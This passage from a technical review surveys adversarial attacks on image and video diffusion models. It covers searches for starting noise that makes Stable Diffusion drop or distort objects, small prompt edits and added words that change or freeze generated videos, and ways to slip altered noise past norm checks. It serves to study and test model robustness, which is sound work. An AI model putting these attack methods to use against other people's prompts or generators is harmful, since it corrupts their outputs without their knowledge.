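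The prompts that fail are ordinary phrases. With "A photo of a cat tracking bears", 96% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 contained no cat. With "Cat fighting fish", 97% contained no cat because the model treated the phrase as the name of a kind of fish, a mistake that Stable Diffusion 1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd did not make. Pictures of a cat chasing dogs failed 66% of the time, and pictures of a cat playing with dogs failed 29% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of these scenes are rare in real photographs, and that others require a pose the model can't draw.

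The last kind of failure uses a vector that corresponds to no word. When the attacker adds it to the end of the prompt, the model draws something else, such as a car instead of a cat, even though the prompt's overall meaning hardly seems to change. CLIP, the text encoder in this test, scored the altered prompt as closer to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546), yet the model always drew a car. Some of these vectors worked on many different prompts. An attacker can't type such a vector into a website and so has to control the program that runs the model.

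The table reports human judgments. A prompt counted as a success for the search if more than 10% of 100 pictures generated from random noise failed, and an added vector counted as a success if more than 80% did. The failure rates cover only these successful prompts and vectors.

| Model | Search | Prompts found | Failure rate with those prompts | Vectors found | Failure rate with those vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
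| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 59.8% | 67.5% | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Baseline | 6.4% | 29.5% | 0% | – |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 52.1% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| DeepFloyd | Baseline | 3.5% | 18.7% | 0% | – |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 70.7% | 76.4% | 88.0% | 94.7% |

The baseline picked whichever suggested word lowered a classifier's score most and tried vectors at random.

DeepFloyd uses a large language model as its text encoder, which helps with some kinds of prompt. Prompts that confuse the relationship between a noun and a verb failed in 90% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 27% from DeepFloyd. For prompts about particular actions, the rates were 66% and 50%. But DeepFloyd was nearly as easy to break with bad noise (75%, against 81% for Stable Diffusion 2.1), so a better text encoder doesn't seem to protect against it.

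### Could a user draw this noise?

If the search finds only noise that a random number generator would never produce, its results matter to an attacker who can set the noise but not to ordinary users. One way to check is to measure the length, or norm, of the noise.

Stable Diffusion starts from 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers when it makes a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The norm of standard normal noise with d entries is close to √d, here 128, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. In a space with this many dimensions, almost every draw has nearly the same norm. If the attacker then moves every entry by s, in a direction that has nothing to do with its value, the norm becomes

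```
‖z + d‖  ≈  √16,384 · √(1 + s²)  =  128 · √(1 + s²)
```

| Noise | Norm | Standard deviations above 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 128.0 | 0 |
| Every entry moved by 0.1 | 128.6 | 0.9 |
| Largest variance that SAGE accepts (1.05) | 131.2 | 4.5 |
| Every entry moved by 1 | 181.0 | 75 |

Changes of 0.1 per entry are impossible to detect from the norm of the noise. SAGE's limit allows changes of 1, which raise the norm far above that of any noise a user could draw at random. The attacker could scale the altered noise back to a norm of 128, but moving every entry by exactly 1 also flattens the distribution of the values. With 16,384 values, this flattening should be easy to detect.

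The limit itself doesn't keep the noise normal, so Liu and colleagues tested for this separately. They flagged noise as abnormal if it failed the Shapiro-Wilk test at the 5% level, or if its mean crossed 0.05 or its variance crossed 1.05. By these standards, 87% of the bad noise for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was normal, so most successful searches must have stayed well inside the limit. If the changes are unrelated to the original values, a variance of 1.05 allows a typical change of about 0.22 per entry, which a search would reach in nine steps of average size if each entry kept moving in one direction.

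Very unusual noise can pass these tests. In genuine noise with this many entries, the standard deviation is 0.011 for the variance and 0.008 for the mean, so the thresholds are 4.5 and more than 6 standard deviations away, respectively. The tests also don't cover the order of the values, and neither do the checks on codes submitted to a GAN.

Recent evidence suggests that this gap matters for diffusion models. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) optimised starting noise to get more varied pictures from one prompt. The optimised noise still had a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a normal distribution of values, but it was no longer ordinary random noise. The search had mostly changed its low frequencies, which are the broad light and dark patches across the array. SAGE's noise could have a similar pattern and still pass all of SAGE's tests.

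Liu and colleagues also argue that random draws can land in a region of bad noise with "meaningful probability". Starting from a piece of type-1 noise, they gradually widened the range of each entry and found a connected region in which every sample gave a similar distorted picture. But this region is a box in 16,384 dimensions, and a random draw is very unlikely to land in such a box even when it is very wide. If each entry's range covered 99.9% of the normal distribution, a random draw would land inside the box about once in 13 million attempts. The true region of bad noise may be much larger than the box, but the experiment does not show this.

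The best evidence comes from random draws. For each model, Liu and colleagues generated 25,000 pictures of their five fragile objects, using the plainest prompt and unaltered noise. The object was missing in 2.7% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.5% from GLIDE. Those are too many pictures for seven people to check, so the classifiers probably counted the failures, and some may be false. Still, ordinary users of Stable Diffusion 2.1 can probably run into type-2 failures, perhaps once in 37 pictures for an object of this kind. Liu and colleagues say that random draws can also produce the distorted pictures, but give no rate.

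### Cheaper gradients

SAGE's shortcut still traces the gradient through 20 denoising steps. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, trace it through only one. They start from the fact that the finished picture is the starting noise minus a sum of contributions from the network:

```
picture  =  noise  −  (1/N) · ( u_N + u_(N−1) + … + u_1 )
```

Here u_N is the network's contribution at the first of N steps and u_1 at the last. Each contribution depends on those before it, so calculating the full gradient takes a lot of computation. Dou and colleagues treat all except u_N as constants. In effect, the search changes the noise in roughly the same direction as the intended change to the finished picture.

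On a model that works directly with pixels, this method took 1.6 seconds per gradient, compared with 19 and 30 seconds for two methods that trace the whole process. It used 6 gigabytes of memory, while they used 9 and 11.

They also prove that the error in the gradient is at most λ²ρ/(1 − λ), where ρ is an upper bound on how steep the objective can be and λ describes how quickly a parallel version of the denoising process converges. With λ = 0.1 the error is at most about 1% of ρ, but with λ = 0.5 it could be half of ρ. They infer that λ is small from earlier work in which parallel denoising needed only a few rounds.

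An experiment by Dou and colleagues shows how easily a noise search can fool the classifier used to judge the pictures. They generated 1,179 pictures that a standard classifier labelled correctly, then altered the starting noise by at most 0.1 per entry to make the classifier mislabel them. The method succeeded for 96% of the pictures, compared with about 52% for the two full methods, and changed the pictures less. The average LPIPS distance was 0.023, so the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. Dou and colleagues wanted to fool the classifier, but in a search for failures of the generator, nearly all of these results would be false alarms. A better gradient therefore makes an accurate classifier more important, since the search will also find the classifier's mistakes faster.

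Some newer models avoid the problem by making a picture in one step. *CARINOX* (2025), a method for improving starting noise, uses such models because the gradient then passes through the network only once and doesn't degrade. The paper also warns that a search can push the noise out of the normal range and spoil the picture, which is what an attacker would want.

### Good and bad draws

Several groups have tried to find starting noise that improves the picture. Their results also show how much the noise decides.

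According to *Golden RPG* (2026), most researchers long assumed that the starting noise carries no information, so that only the network and the denoising procedure matter. One reason to doubt this is that training never quite turns a picture into pure noise. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *IS-Diff*, write the noisiest training example as

```
x_T  =  √ᾱ_T · x_0  +  √(1 − ᾱ_T) · ε
```

where x_0 is the picture, ε is pure noise, and ᾱ_T is very small but not zero. The network always sees a faint trace of a real picture in training and can learn to use it. At use it receives pure noise, and it may then treat an accidental patch of high values as the trace of an object. *Noise Projection* (2025) blames a similar mismatch for pictures that don't match their prompts.

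Lyu and colleagues studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a photograph. With pure random noise, the filled-in part was often hollow or didn't fit the rest. They got better results by building the noise from the colours in the visible part.

Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, compared ordinary seeds that any user could draw. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds and made 480 pictures with each of five seeds. The best seed gave the right number of objects in 41% of its pictures, and the other four seeds did so in 28–32%. Differences this large would occur by chance about once in 8,000 trials. With new kinds of object, the best seed was right in 38% of its pictures and the worst in 17.5%.

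The reason seems to be the layout. A given seed tends to put objects in the same places regardless of the prompt. One seed that spread objects out diagonally produced two objects correctly in 14 of 16 pictures, while another that squeezed them into small areas did so in only 3.

Li and colleagues then tested 100 seeds and kept the three best for each task. Using these seeds raised counting accuracy from 37.5% to 43.0% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 34.3% to 40.3% on another model, PixArt-α, so both models still got most of the counting prompts wrong. On Stable Diffusion, nearly all of the gain came from pictures of three or four objects.

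Starting noise has a smaller effect on general picture quality. In *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Miao, Poupart and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce suitable starting noise for each prompt, with a penalty for departing from the normal distribution. The network raised a combined score for appearance and match with the prompt from 55.29 to 55.58, even though they had trained it on the same measures. The gain was even smaller when the model took more denoising steps.

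These results are compatible with SAGE's, because a model can be reliable with nearly all random noise and still fail with deliberately chosen noise. Li and colleagues studied a task that depends heavily on layout, and Miao and colleagues averaged over many kinds of prompts. SAGE searches for the worst noise it can find, so its results are little guide to how a model handles typical random noise.

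### Newer models

Harrington and colleagues found that two recent fast models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, often draw nearly the same picture for a prompt whatever the seed. They could still get very different pictures by optimising the starting noise. They measured variety in sets of four pictures with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct pictures in a set. Random noise gave a score of 2.0 for both models. Optimised noise raised it to 4.0, the maximum, for SDXL-Turbo and to 2.8 for FLUX.

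Their search also included a term that keeps the norm realistic:

```
maximise   (d − 1) · log‖z‖  −  ½ · ‖z‖²
```

The likelihood of the noise's norm is largest at √(d − 1), where d is the number of entries, or about 128 for 16,384 entries. The models can produce unusual pictures from noise with an ordinary norm, although random draws rarely do so. An attacker could use the same likelihood term to get past a check on the norm.

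The noise also seems to affect the layout in the newest models. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) measured when each level of detail becomes fixed during denoising in FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.2-klein-base. The coarse structure that distinguishes one seed from another settled first. This fits Harrington and colleagues' finding that low frequencies matter most, and it means later steps have little chance to correct a bad layout.

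However, choosing the noise does not completely control the picture. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that the same prompt, seed and starting noise can give different results depending on whether a graphics processor makes the picture alone or in a batch. An attacker who has found noise that causes a failure on a home computer might not get exactly the same failure from a busy server.

It is less clear whether newer models still fail as badly as those that Liu and colleagues tested. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some starting noise produces pictures that match the prompt with little guidance, while other noise produces pictures that drift from it even with strong guidance, so the milder problem persists. But none of these later papers repeats SAGE's search for distorted pictures or missing objects on a current model. Random failures fell from 9.2% to 2.7% between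 two versions of Stable Diffusion, which suggests that better models fail less often with ordinary noise. However, SAGE's search still found distorted or missing objects in most of its runs on the better version. If different seeds now give nearly the same picture, isolated failures from random seeds may also be less likely, but a prompt that the model misinterprets will fail with almost every seed.

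## Small prompt changes that make image and video models draw the wrong thing

Few people who use an image generator can set its starting noise, but nearly all of them write a prompt. By changing a few characters or words in that prompt, an attacker can make the model leave out the requested object, merge it with something else or draw a different object instead. These attacks aim to make the output wrong, whereas other adversarial prompts aim to get forbidden content past a filter.

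To do any harm, the attacker has to alter someone else's prompt. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025), a study of video generators, suggests that this could happen through an autocomplete plug-in or other third-party software that handles prompts.

The prompt's vectors, together called the text embedding, guide every step of noise removal, so a few characters that change the embedding can change the whole picture.

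### Five extra characters

Two studies from 2023 established the idea on early versions of Stable Diffusion. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, attacked version 1.4 without generating any pictures during the search. They needed only its text encoder, which comes from CLIP and is public. The attacker may add one "word" of five characters to the prompt, and looks for the word that moves the embedding furthest:

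```
minimise   cos( τ(x), τ(x′) )
```

Here τ is the text encoder, x is the original prompt and x′ is the altered one. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

The researchers measured the effect with the CLIP score, which rates how well the finished picture matches the original prompt. Over 20 prompts with ten pictures each, the average was 0.277 without an attack and 0.271 with five random characters. The best of three search methods, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates candidates and keeps the good ones, lowered it to 0.203. They didn't set a score below which a picture counts as wrong, so there is no success rate.

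In one example, adding a string beginning with "E" to a prompt for a black bicycle against a brick wall produced something like a robot. Zhuang and colleagues wondered whether "wall" and "E" together had evoked the film *WALL-E*. But adding just "E" or "WALLE" left the score at about 0.29, while the full string lowered it to 0.217.

A targeted version of the attack tries to erase one object. To erase a young man, the researchers had ChatGPT write ten scenes ending in "and a young man", then compared the embeddings with and without that phrase. They limited the search to the embedding entries that moved in the same direction in all ten pairs. The pictures' match score with the unwanted object fell from 0.229 to 0.186. The claim that the rest of the picture hardly changes relies on examples.

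*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) later ran the same attack on the same model, with 50,000 pictures per test, and found a weaker effect. On prompts of the form "A photo of" plus an object, the genetic version lowered the CLIP score from 0.279 to 0.257. On long descriptions, the score stayed at 0.318. Xia and colleagues don't make clear whether they compared the pictures with the original or the altered prompt, and using the altered one could hide some of the damage. But the FID, which ignores the prompt, also showed no damage on long prompts.

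### Keeping the noun and changing the rest

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, judged each altered prompt by the picture it produced. Their method, ATM, replaces or adds words but has to keep the noun that names the object. It minimises a sum of three terms:

```
max( 0,  h_y − max over i≠y of h_i + κ )  +  λ · CE  +  γ · (1 − S)
```

h_y is a CLIP classifier's score for the right class, and the h_i are its scores for all the others. The first term stays above zero until a wrong class leads by the margin κ. CE is high when a language model finds the word sequence unlikely, and S measures how close the new prompt's meaning is to the old one. (One of the paper's formulas maximises the first term, which would make the object clearer and must be a slip.)

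Words are separate items, so the search can't move smoothly from one to the next. Du and colleagues therefore use a weighted mixture of all words in the vocabulary at each position. They adjust the weights by gradient descent for 100 steps, then sample up to 100 actual prompts from them. An attack succeeds if the classifier no longer assigns the picture to the right class.

Over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, ATM succeeded 91.1% of the time on short prompts, while random changes succeeded 79.2% of the time, so the search added only 12 points. On long prompts, ATM succeeded 81.2% of the time and random changes 41.4%, but the random changes also altered the text less. Du and colleagues give no failure rate for unaltered prompts, so some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes by the model or the classifier.

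Xia and colleagues' results for ATM are hard to reconcile with these. For short prompts, they report the same FID as Du and colleagues to two decimal places, which suggests they copied the figure. For long prompts, they report an FID of 16.3, slightly better than for the unaltered prompts, while Du and colleagues report 29.7.

The examples in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* do show how an object gets lost:

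- **Dropped:** When "peafowl" replaced "peak" in a description of a mountain, the mountain disappeared. Some objects take shape in fewer steps than others, and the faster one can claim the outline.
- **Merged:** A prompt for a silver salmon and a feather produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. The researchers got nearly the same picture by starting with the salmon alone and switching to the feather early on. Switching to a magician produced no such mixture.
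- **Replaced:** Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" turned the animal into a baseball bat.

The position of a word can also affect what the model draws. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still produced clogs.

### What counts as a small change

An altered prompt can keep the original noun and still be a different request. Someone who asks for a bat and a ball probably wants a baseball bat, so the model in that example followed the new prompt. A description that begins "A type of pistol" is also a request for a pistol, even if it later mentions leather uppers. One of the altered prompts that Du and colleagues tried on DALL-E 2 describes an "artichoke crab".

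Text has no equivalent of changing every pixel by a few grey levels, because a reader can see every changed letter, and a single one can change the meaning, as when "bat" becomes "cat". Researchers often measure the size of a change by the Levenshtein distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters but doesn't measure changes in meaning.

Checks on meaning are unreliable as well. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) cite a study of word-level attacks in which 56.5% of the altered sentences had a different meaning from the originals. They therefore change single characters, and they follow a rule from earlier research on image generators that forbids adding any new English word to the prompt. Without this rule, changing one character can produce the name of a different object, which the model then correctly draws.

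The rule still lets an attacker destroy a word. Xia and colleagues' own attack replaces three characters inside the prompt and adds three at the end, and it can turn "bicycle" into "bic)cle". It lowered the CLIP score to 0.149 on short prompts and 0.253 on long ones, much further than the older attacks. Nearly all of the effect came from the replaced characters, which alone gave 0.163 and 0.256. Added characters alone gave 0.259 and 0.323, so noise after an intact prompt did little harm. The prompt no longer contains the object's name, but a person can still guess the damaged word. That makes this a better example of a small change than "artichoke crab".

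Another possible test is whether the altered prompt is still grammatical. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, compares examples of these attacks and finds that only ATM's added words keep the prompt grammatical, while ATM's replaced words and Zhuang and colleagues' five characters make it ungrammatical.

### Changing a word in a video prompt

Video models can fail in a way that image models can't: every frame looks right, but nothing moves. T2VAttack therefore has separate attacks on content and motion. Both try to lower a score f of the generated video while the altered prompt X′ stays close to the original X:

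```
maximise   f(G(X)) − f(G(X′))     subject to   similarity(X, X′) ≥ ε

content:   f  =  cosine between the embeddings of the original prompt and the video
motion:    f  =  sum of the optical flow between neighbouring frames
```

The embeddings come from ViCLIP, a network that matches videos with descriptions. Optical flow measures how far things move from one frame to the next, and a completely still video scores zero. Li and colleagues rescale both scores to run from 0 to 100.

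The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters, only the ability to generate many videos. In the first version, T2VAttack-S, the attacker replaces up to three words with synonyms:

1. Remove each word in turn, generate a video and see how far the score falls. This ranks the words by importance.
2. For the most important word, look up synonyms in the WordNet database and keep those with a similar enough meaning and the same part of speech.
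3. Generate a video with each synonym. If any of them lowers the score to 50 for content or 10 for motion, choose the one closest to the original text and stop. Otherwise, go on to the next word.

This takes about 34 videos per prompt on average. The second, simpler version, T2VAttack-I, tries 64 different random words in front of the prompt, one at a time, and keeps the one whose video scores lowest. A variant then scrambles the letters of the added word to disguise it, which makes the attack somewhat weaker.

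The researchers attacked four open models with 105 prompts for content and 52 for motion. They chose prompts that all four models handled well, so that a bad result was less likely to come from a prompt that was too hard. For comparison, they also adapted Zhuang and colleagues' five-character attack to each model's text encoder. The table shows the average scores, using the best of three search methods for the five-character attack.

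| Model and text encoder | Score | Original prompt | Five characters | Synonyms | One added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope, CLIP | Content | 81.1 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| CogVideoX, T5 | Content | 79.8 | 77.0 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Open-Sora, T5 | Content | 80.1 | 77.7 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| HunyuanVideo, Llama | Content | 83.0 | 82.2 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| ModelScope, CLIP | Motion | 45.2 | 39.8 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
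| CogVideoX, T5 | Motion | 83.6 | 76.9 | 29.3 | 20.7 |
| Open-Sora, T5 | Motion | 67.9 | 69.3 | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| HunyuanVideo, Llama | Motion | 72.1 | 73.5 | 36.6 | 42.2 |

The added word almost stopped the motion in videos from ModelScope and Open-Sora. Some attacks on CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo lowered the motion score only by making the moving object smaller or the background move less.

Stopping the motion often damaged the content too, so Li and colleagues tested an objective on ModelScope that also rewards similarity to a still version of the original video. With the strongest setting, the motion score fell by 38.4 points instead of 41.8, and the similarity between the attacked and original videos rose from 67 to 86 out of 100. An attacker can therefore largely freeze a video while keeping most of its content.

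The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but some are much easier to notice than others. Changing "drinking" to "drink", which no reader would take as a different request, was enough to remove a panda from a café in CogVideoX's video. But the search also changed a cow running to join a herd into "a moo-cow lam to conjoin a herd", and kangaroos that box into kangaroos that "package". These substitutions arise because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses the prompt didn't intend.

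The added words have a similar problem. Those that damaged content most were disproportionately nouns, as in "marmot close up of grapes on a rotating table". A model that draws a marmot has arguably followed that prompt. Li and colleagues say that replacing pandas with women wouldn't make a valid attack, but they don't apply that standard to added nouns.

### The worst of 64 videos

The effect of an added word depends heavily on how many words the attacker tries. On ModelScope, the content score fell by 11.9 points with 8 attempts, 16.7 with 16, 20.3 with 32 and 25.1 with 64. Each doubling of attempts adds roughly four points to the drop, so a single random word would probably do very little on average. Replacing the first word of the prompt, usually "a", with a random word lowered the score by only 4.0 points.

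Some of the damage could come from unlucky starting noise. If each attempt used new noise, the worst of 64 videos would score below average without any change to the prompt. A fair comparison would be the worst of 64 videos from the original prompt, which Li and colleagues don't report. ViCLIP scores both guide the search and measure its success, so the search may have found videos that ViCLIP wrongly scored low as well as bad videos, much as searches for bad starting noise fooled their surrogate classifiers.

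The synonym results in the table allow three word replacements, although the paper's summary emphasizes single words. With only one replacement, ModelScope's content score fell by 16.1 points instead of 24.4.

The five-character attack had little effect on the videos. On ModelScope, it lowered the content score by 2.3 to 3.3 points, depending on the search method, while deleting the first word of the prompt lowered it by 2.4. But the attack moved the text embedding by a cosine distance of 0.14 to 0.26, about as far as the added word did (0.21). Prompts whose embeddings moved furthest were no more likely to produce bad videos, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.08.

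The added word must also work through the embedding, because the prompt affects the video only through it. The effect probably depends on the direction of the change, since an embedding can move a long way and still describe a cyclist, or move just as far and describe something else. Zhuang and colleagues' search can't distinguish these cases because it never generates a video, whereas T2VAttack-I tries 64 directions and keeps the one that produces the worst video. This makes T2VAttack-I a much stronger attack, but it takes far more computation. At its highest quality, HunyuanVideo can take 50 minutes to make one video, although the tests used two-second clips.

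### An attack or an ordinary failure

Image and video models also get unaltered prompts wrong. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (Vemishetty, 2025) found that three Stable Diffusion models (versions 3 and 3.5) and two Janus Pro models struggled to draw a simple geometric shape in the right place. If an attacker alters such a prompt and the model misplaces the shape, the attack has not revealed a new kind of error.

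Blaming a failure on the alteration requires knowing that the model usually draws the original prompt correctly and that the altered prompt still asks for the same thing. The failure should also persist with new starting noise and occur more often than after a random change of the same size. T2VAttack meets the condition on original prompts well but the others less well. Some phrases found by SAGE's prompt search, such as a cat tracking bears, are hard prompts rather than altered versions of easy ones.

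*MetaLogic* (2025) uses logic to reword a prompt without changing its meaning, for example by swapping the two sides of an "and", and checks whether the two pictures agree. On Flux.dev and DALL-E 3, the pictures disagreed in 54% of cases when only the order changed, and in 86% when the rewording used the distributive law, which turns "A and (B or C)" into "(A and B) or (A and C)". The errors included missing and duplicated objects, but also shifts in position, which can occur even when the prompt stays the same. These are ordinary failures, since nobody searched for the most damaging wording, but they show that newer models can still react badly to changes that leave the request's meaning intact.

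### Stronger encoders and automatic rewriting

HunyuanVideo is the best test of whether newer designs help. It has 13 billion parameters, uses a Llama language model as its text encoder and rewrites prompts before generating video. It was less vulnerable than the other models, mostly in motion, but the effect was still large. The better of the two attacks lowered its content score by 29%, compared with 31–38% for the other models, and its motion score by 49%, compared with 75–92%. The synonyms that slowed its motion also differed more from the original text than those used on the other models.

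It isn't clear which feature makes HunyuanVideo more resistant, because it also differs from the other models in size and training. The T5 encoders in CogVideoX and Open-Sora are also language models, but the content of those models' videos suffered at least as much as that of ModelScope, which uses an older CLIP encoder. Li and colleagues write that prompt rewriting "effectively neutralizes" the added word. But the word still lowered HunyuanVideo's content score by 21 points and its motion score by 30, so rewriting removed at most part of the effect.

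Random changes to a prompt seem to matter less than deliberate ones. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested image models with ordinary disturbances to the prompt. For FLUX-1.1-Pro, the average score for how well the picture matched the description was almost the same with the disturbances (32.05) as without them (32.00). However, an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and a few badly wrong pictures might barely change the average.

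Another approach is to retrain the text encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues find the single-character change that moves a caption's embedding furthest, then adjust the encoder so that the altered caption gets nearly the same embedding as the original. With the new encoder, Stable Diffusion produced better pictures from prompts with altered characters. The rule against new English words also mattered in training. Retraining without it lowered the whole CLIP model's accuracy in recognising ordinary photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%, probably because the encoder learned to treat different words as the same.

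This training is unlikely to help against T2VAttack-I because the attack adds a whole English word to the prompt, and the rule treats that as a change of meaning that the encoder should notice. For example, adding "diffuser" to the front of a prompt makes a cyclist vanish.

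## How these attacks differ from adversarial examples against classifiers

Most adversarial examples against classifiers are slightly altered pictures that the classifier mislabels. The seven attacks in this table vary much more.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What limits the change | Who controls the input | Which output is bad | Who or what judges it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
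| Altered picture, VAE (Kos and colleagues) | Picture entering the encoder | Weighted penalty on pixel changes | Someone who plants a picture for others to compress | Picture of a chosen class | A classifier, or people for faces | The latent attack produced the chosen digit in 76% of MNIST tests and 51% of SVHN tests |
| Out-of-domain code, GAN (Pasquini and colleagues) | Latent code | Moments must match the prior's | Visitor to a website | Picture unlike the training data | Pixel differences and the researchers | Small generators imitated shoes and faces, at best to within about 15 grey levels |
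| Type I attack, VAE (Sun, Chen and colleagues) | Picture entering the encoder | Nothing, since a large change is the aim | Whoever supplies the picture | Clean picture that doesn't match the input | Pixel differences and face recognition programs | The input changed at least ten times as much as the output |
| Small code change, VAE (Lu and Chen) | Code on its way to the decoder | Distance from the original code | Someone who intercepts codes | Spoiled or black picture | Similarity measures | Digits came out almost black at the largest change |
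| Altered photograph, diffusion editor (Salman and colleagues) | Photograph | 16 of 255 grey levels per pixel value | The photograph's owner | Any visibly bad edit | Similarity measures and the researchers | Similarity to the normal edit fell to 0.50, compared with 0.75 for random noise |
| Starting noise, text-to-image model (Liu and colleagues) | Starting noise | A change of 1 per entry | Whoever runs the model | Distorted picture or missing object | Classifiers, then people | 81% of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 found a real failure |
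| Altered prompt, video model (T2VAttack) | Words in the prompt | Three synonyms or one added word | Software that handles someone else's prompt | Video with the wrong content or too little motion | Automatic scores | Content scores fell by 29–38% |

### Labels that flip and pictures that drift

A classifier outputs a short list of scores, and as Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues point out, an attacker often needs to change only one or two of them. To make an autoencoder produce a particular picture, an attacker has to control every pixel value, and a 64-by-64 colour picture has 12,288 of them.

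A classifier's label changes all at once. For example, a linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and chooses one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose the weight vector w has length 10 and a picture has a score of 1. A change of size s lowers the score by at most 10s, so a change of just over 0.1 in the direction opposite to w flips the label.

If an autoencoder's output never moves more than 10 times as far as its input, and the target picture is at a distance of 8 from the current output, an attacker must change the input by at least 8/10 = 0.8 to produce the target.

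| Size of the change | Classifier's score | Probability of the original label | Label | Furthest the autoencoder's output can have moved towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | Original | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 62% | Original | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50% | Tie | 13% |
| 0.2 | −1 | 27% | Wrong | 25% |
| 0.4 | −3 | 5% | Wrong | 50% |
| 0.8 | −7 | 0.1% | Wrong | 100% |

The probabilities use the standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^−score). Just past 0.1, the attack on the classifier has fully succeeded, while the autoencoder's output has moved at most an eighth of the distance. Tabacof and colleagues found the same near-proportional trade-off in real autoencoders.

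In this simplified example, the eightfold difference between 0.1 and 0.8 means nothing, because the score and the distance are in different units. A classifier with a score of 8 would also need a change of 0.8. However, the sudden change in one column and the gradual change in the other do carry over to real models. The 0.8 is also only a minimum. An autoencoder may stretch changes tenfold in one direction and hardly at all in others, so an attacker might need a far larger change to reach the target, or might never reach it.

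The example also assumes that the attacker wants one particular picture. If the attacker only wants to spoil the output, and moving it by 1 already ruins it, a change of 0.1 could be enough, the same as for the classifier.

The sudden flip can return when a person reads the output. In the compression scenario, the receiver reads the digit in a house number as either a 1 or a 7. If that reading changes once the output has moved 5 of the 8 units, the attacker may need a change of only 0.5.

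Prompts don't fit the example because words can't be changed gradually. Adding "and a ball" to a prompt changed a bat from an animal into sports equipment in one step.

### The latent code and its prior

In their 2021 survey, Sun and colleagues describe the latent code as an extra attack target that classifiers lack. A GAN contains a classifier, its discriminator, but fooling it after training wouldn't change the images the GAN generates, and the survey marks evasion attacks on the discriminator as not applicable.

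When an attacker alters a photograph to fool a classifier, keeping the change small stops people from noticing it and leaves the right answer the same, since a lion with slightly altered pixels is still a lion. Requiring a latent code to fit the prior has neither effect. Two random codes with 128 entries each have a length of about 11.3 and lie about 16 apart, so an attacker can move from one to the other and get an entirely different picture from an equally ordinary code. People wouldn't notice the change to the code with or without the requirement, because they don't look at codes.

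Only two attacks in the table, those on the GAN and on the starting noise, must keep their input close to what the prior would produce. Lu and Chen's attack on codes uses a distance limit, much like an attack on a classifier, but the distance between two codes doesn't correspond to anything a person can see.

Searching for latent codes also works against classifiers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of classifiers label differently. For example, one classifier might confidently label a picture a lion while the other labels it a race car. The search used no gradients and adjusted the 128 entries of the latent code and two numbers that set the mixture of the two classes. It ran for up to 500 rounds, generating 22 candidates in each and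 moving towards the better ones.

Reznik and colleagues also kept the codes near the prior, by shortening any code longer than 11.5. This is much looser than Pasquini and colleagues' check of four moments. A code in which all 128 entries equal 1 would pass, since its length is 11.3, even though a random draw from the prior would never produce such a code.

### Judging without a label

Researchers can test a classifier on thousands of altered photographs automatically, because each one keeps the label of the original. For most generative models, they need either people or a surrogate classifier to judge the output, and the surrogate makes mistakes of its own.

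An autoencoder is a partial exception because its correct output is its input, but there is no agreed point at which the error becomes a failure. An image editor's output can be compared with its normal edit, though an edit can differ from the normal one without being a failure.

A classifier's answers are also harder to check when the pictures are new, because no correct label is known. BigGAN's pictures had this problem, so Reznik and colleagues recruited 60 people, and ten of them judged each picture. A person's answer matched the majority of the others about 86% of the time. The four classifiers matched people's answers only 49–51% of the time.

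The second figure is less damning than it sounds, because the average had to be about 50%. The researchers chose pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed and asked people to choose between the same two labels, so one classifier always matched the person's answer and the other didn't. The result does show that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to human judgement than the others.

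Seventeen other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures provide a better test. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Participants had to choose one of two labels, so even 81.3% agreement doesn't prove that they saw a clear lion or race car. Anyone who uses people to judge a generator's output should probably let them answer "neither".

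### Success as a rate

An ordinary classifier gives the same picture the same label every time. A diffusion model normally starts each run from new random noise, so an altered prompt or photograph may produce a bad output on one attempt and a good one on the next.

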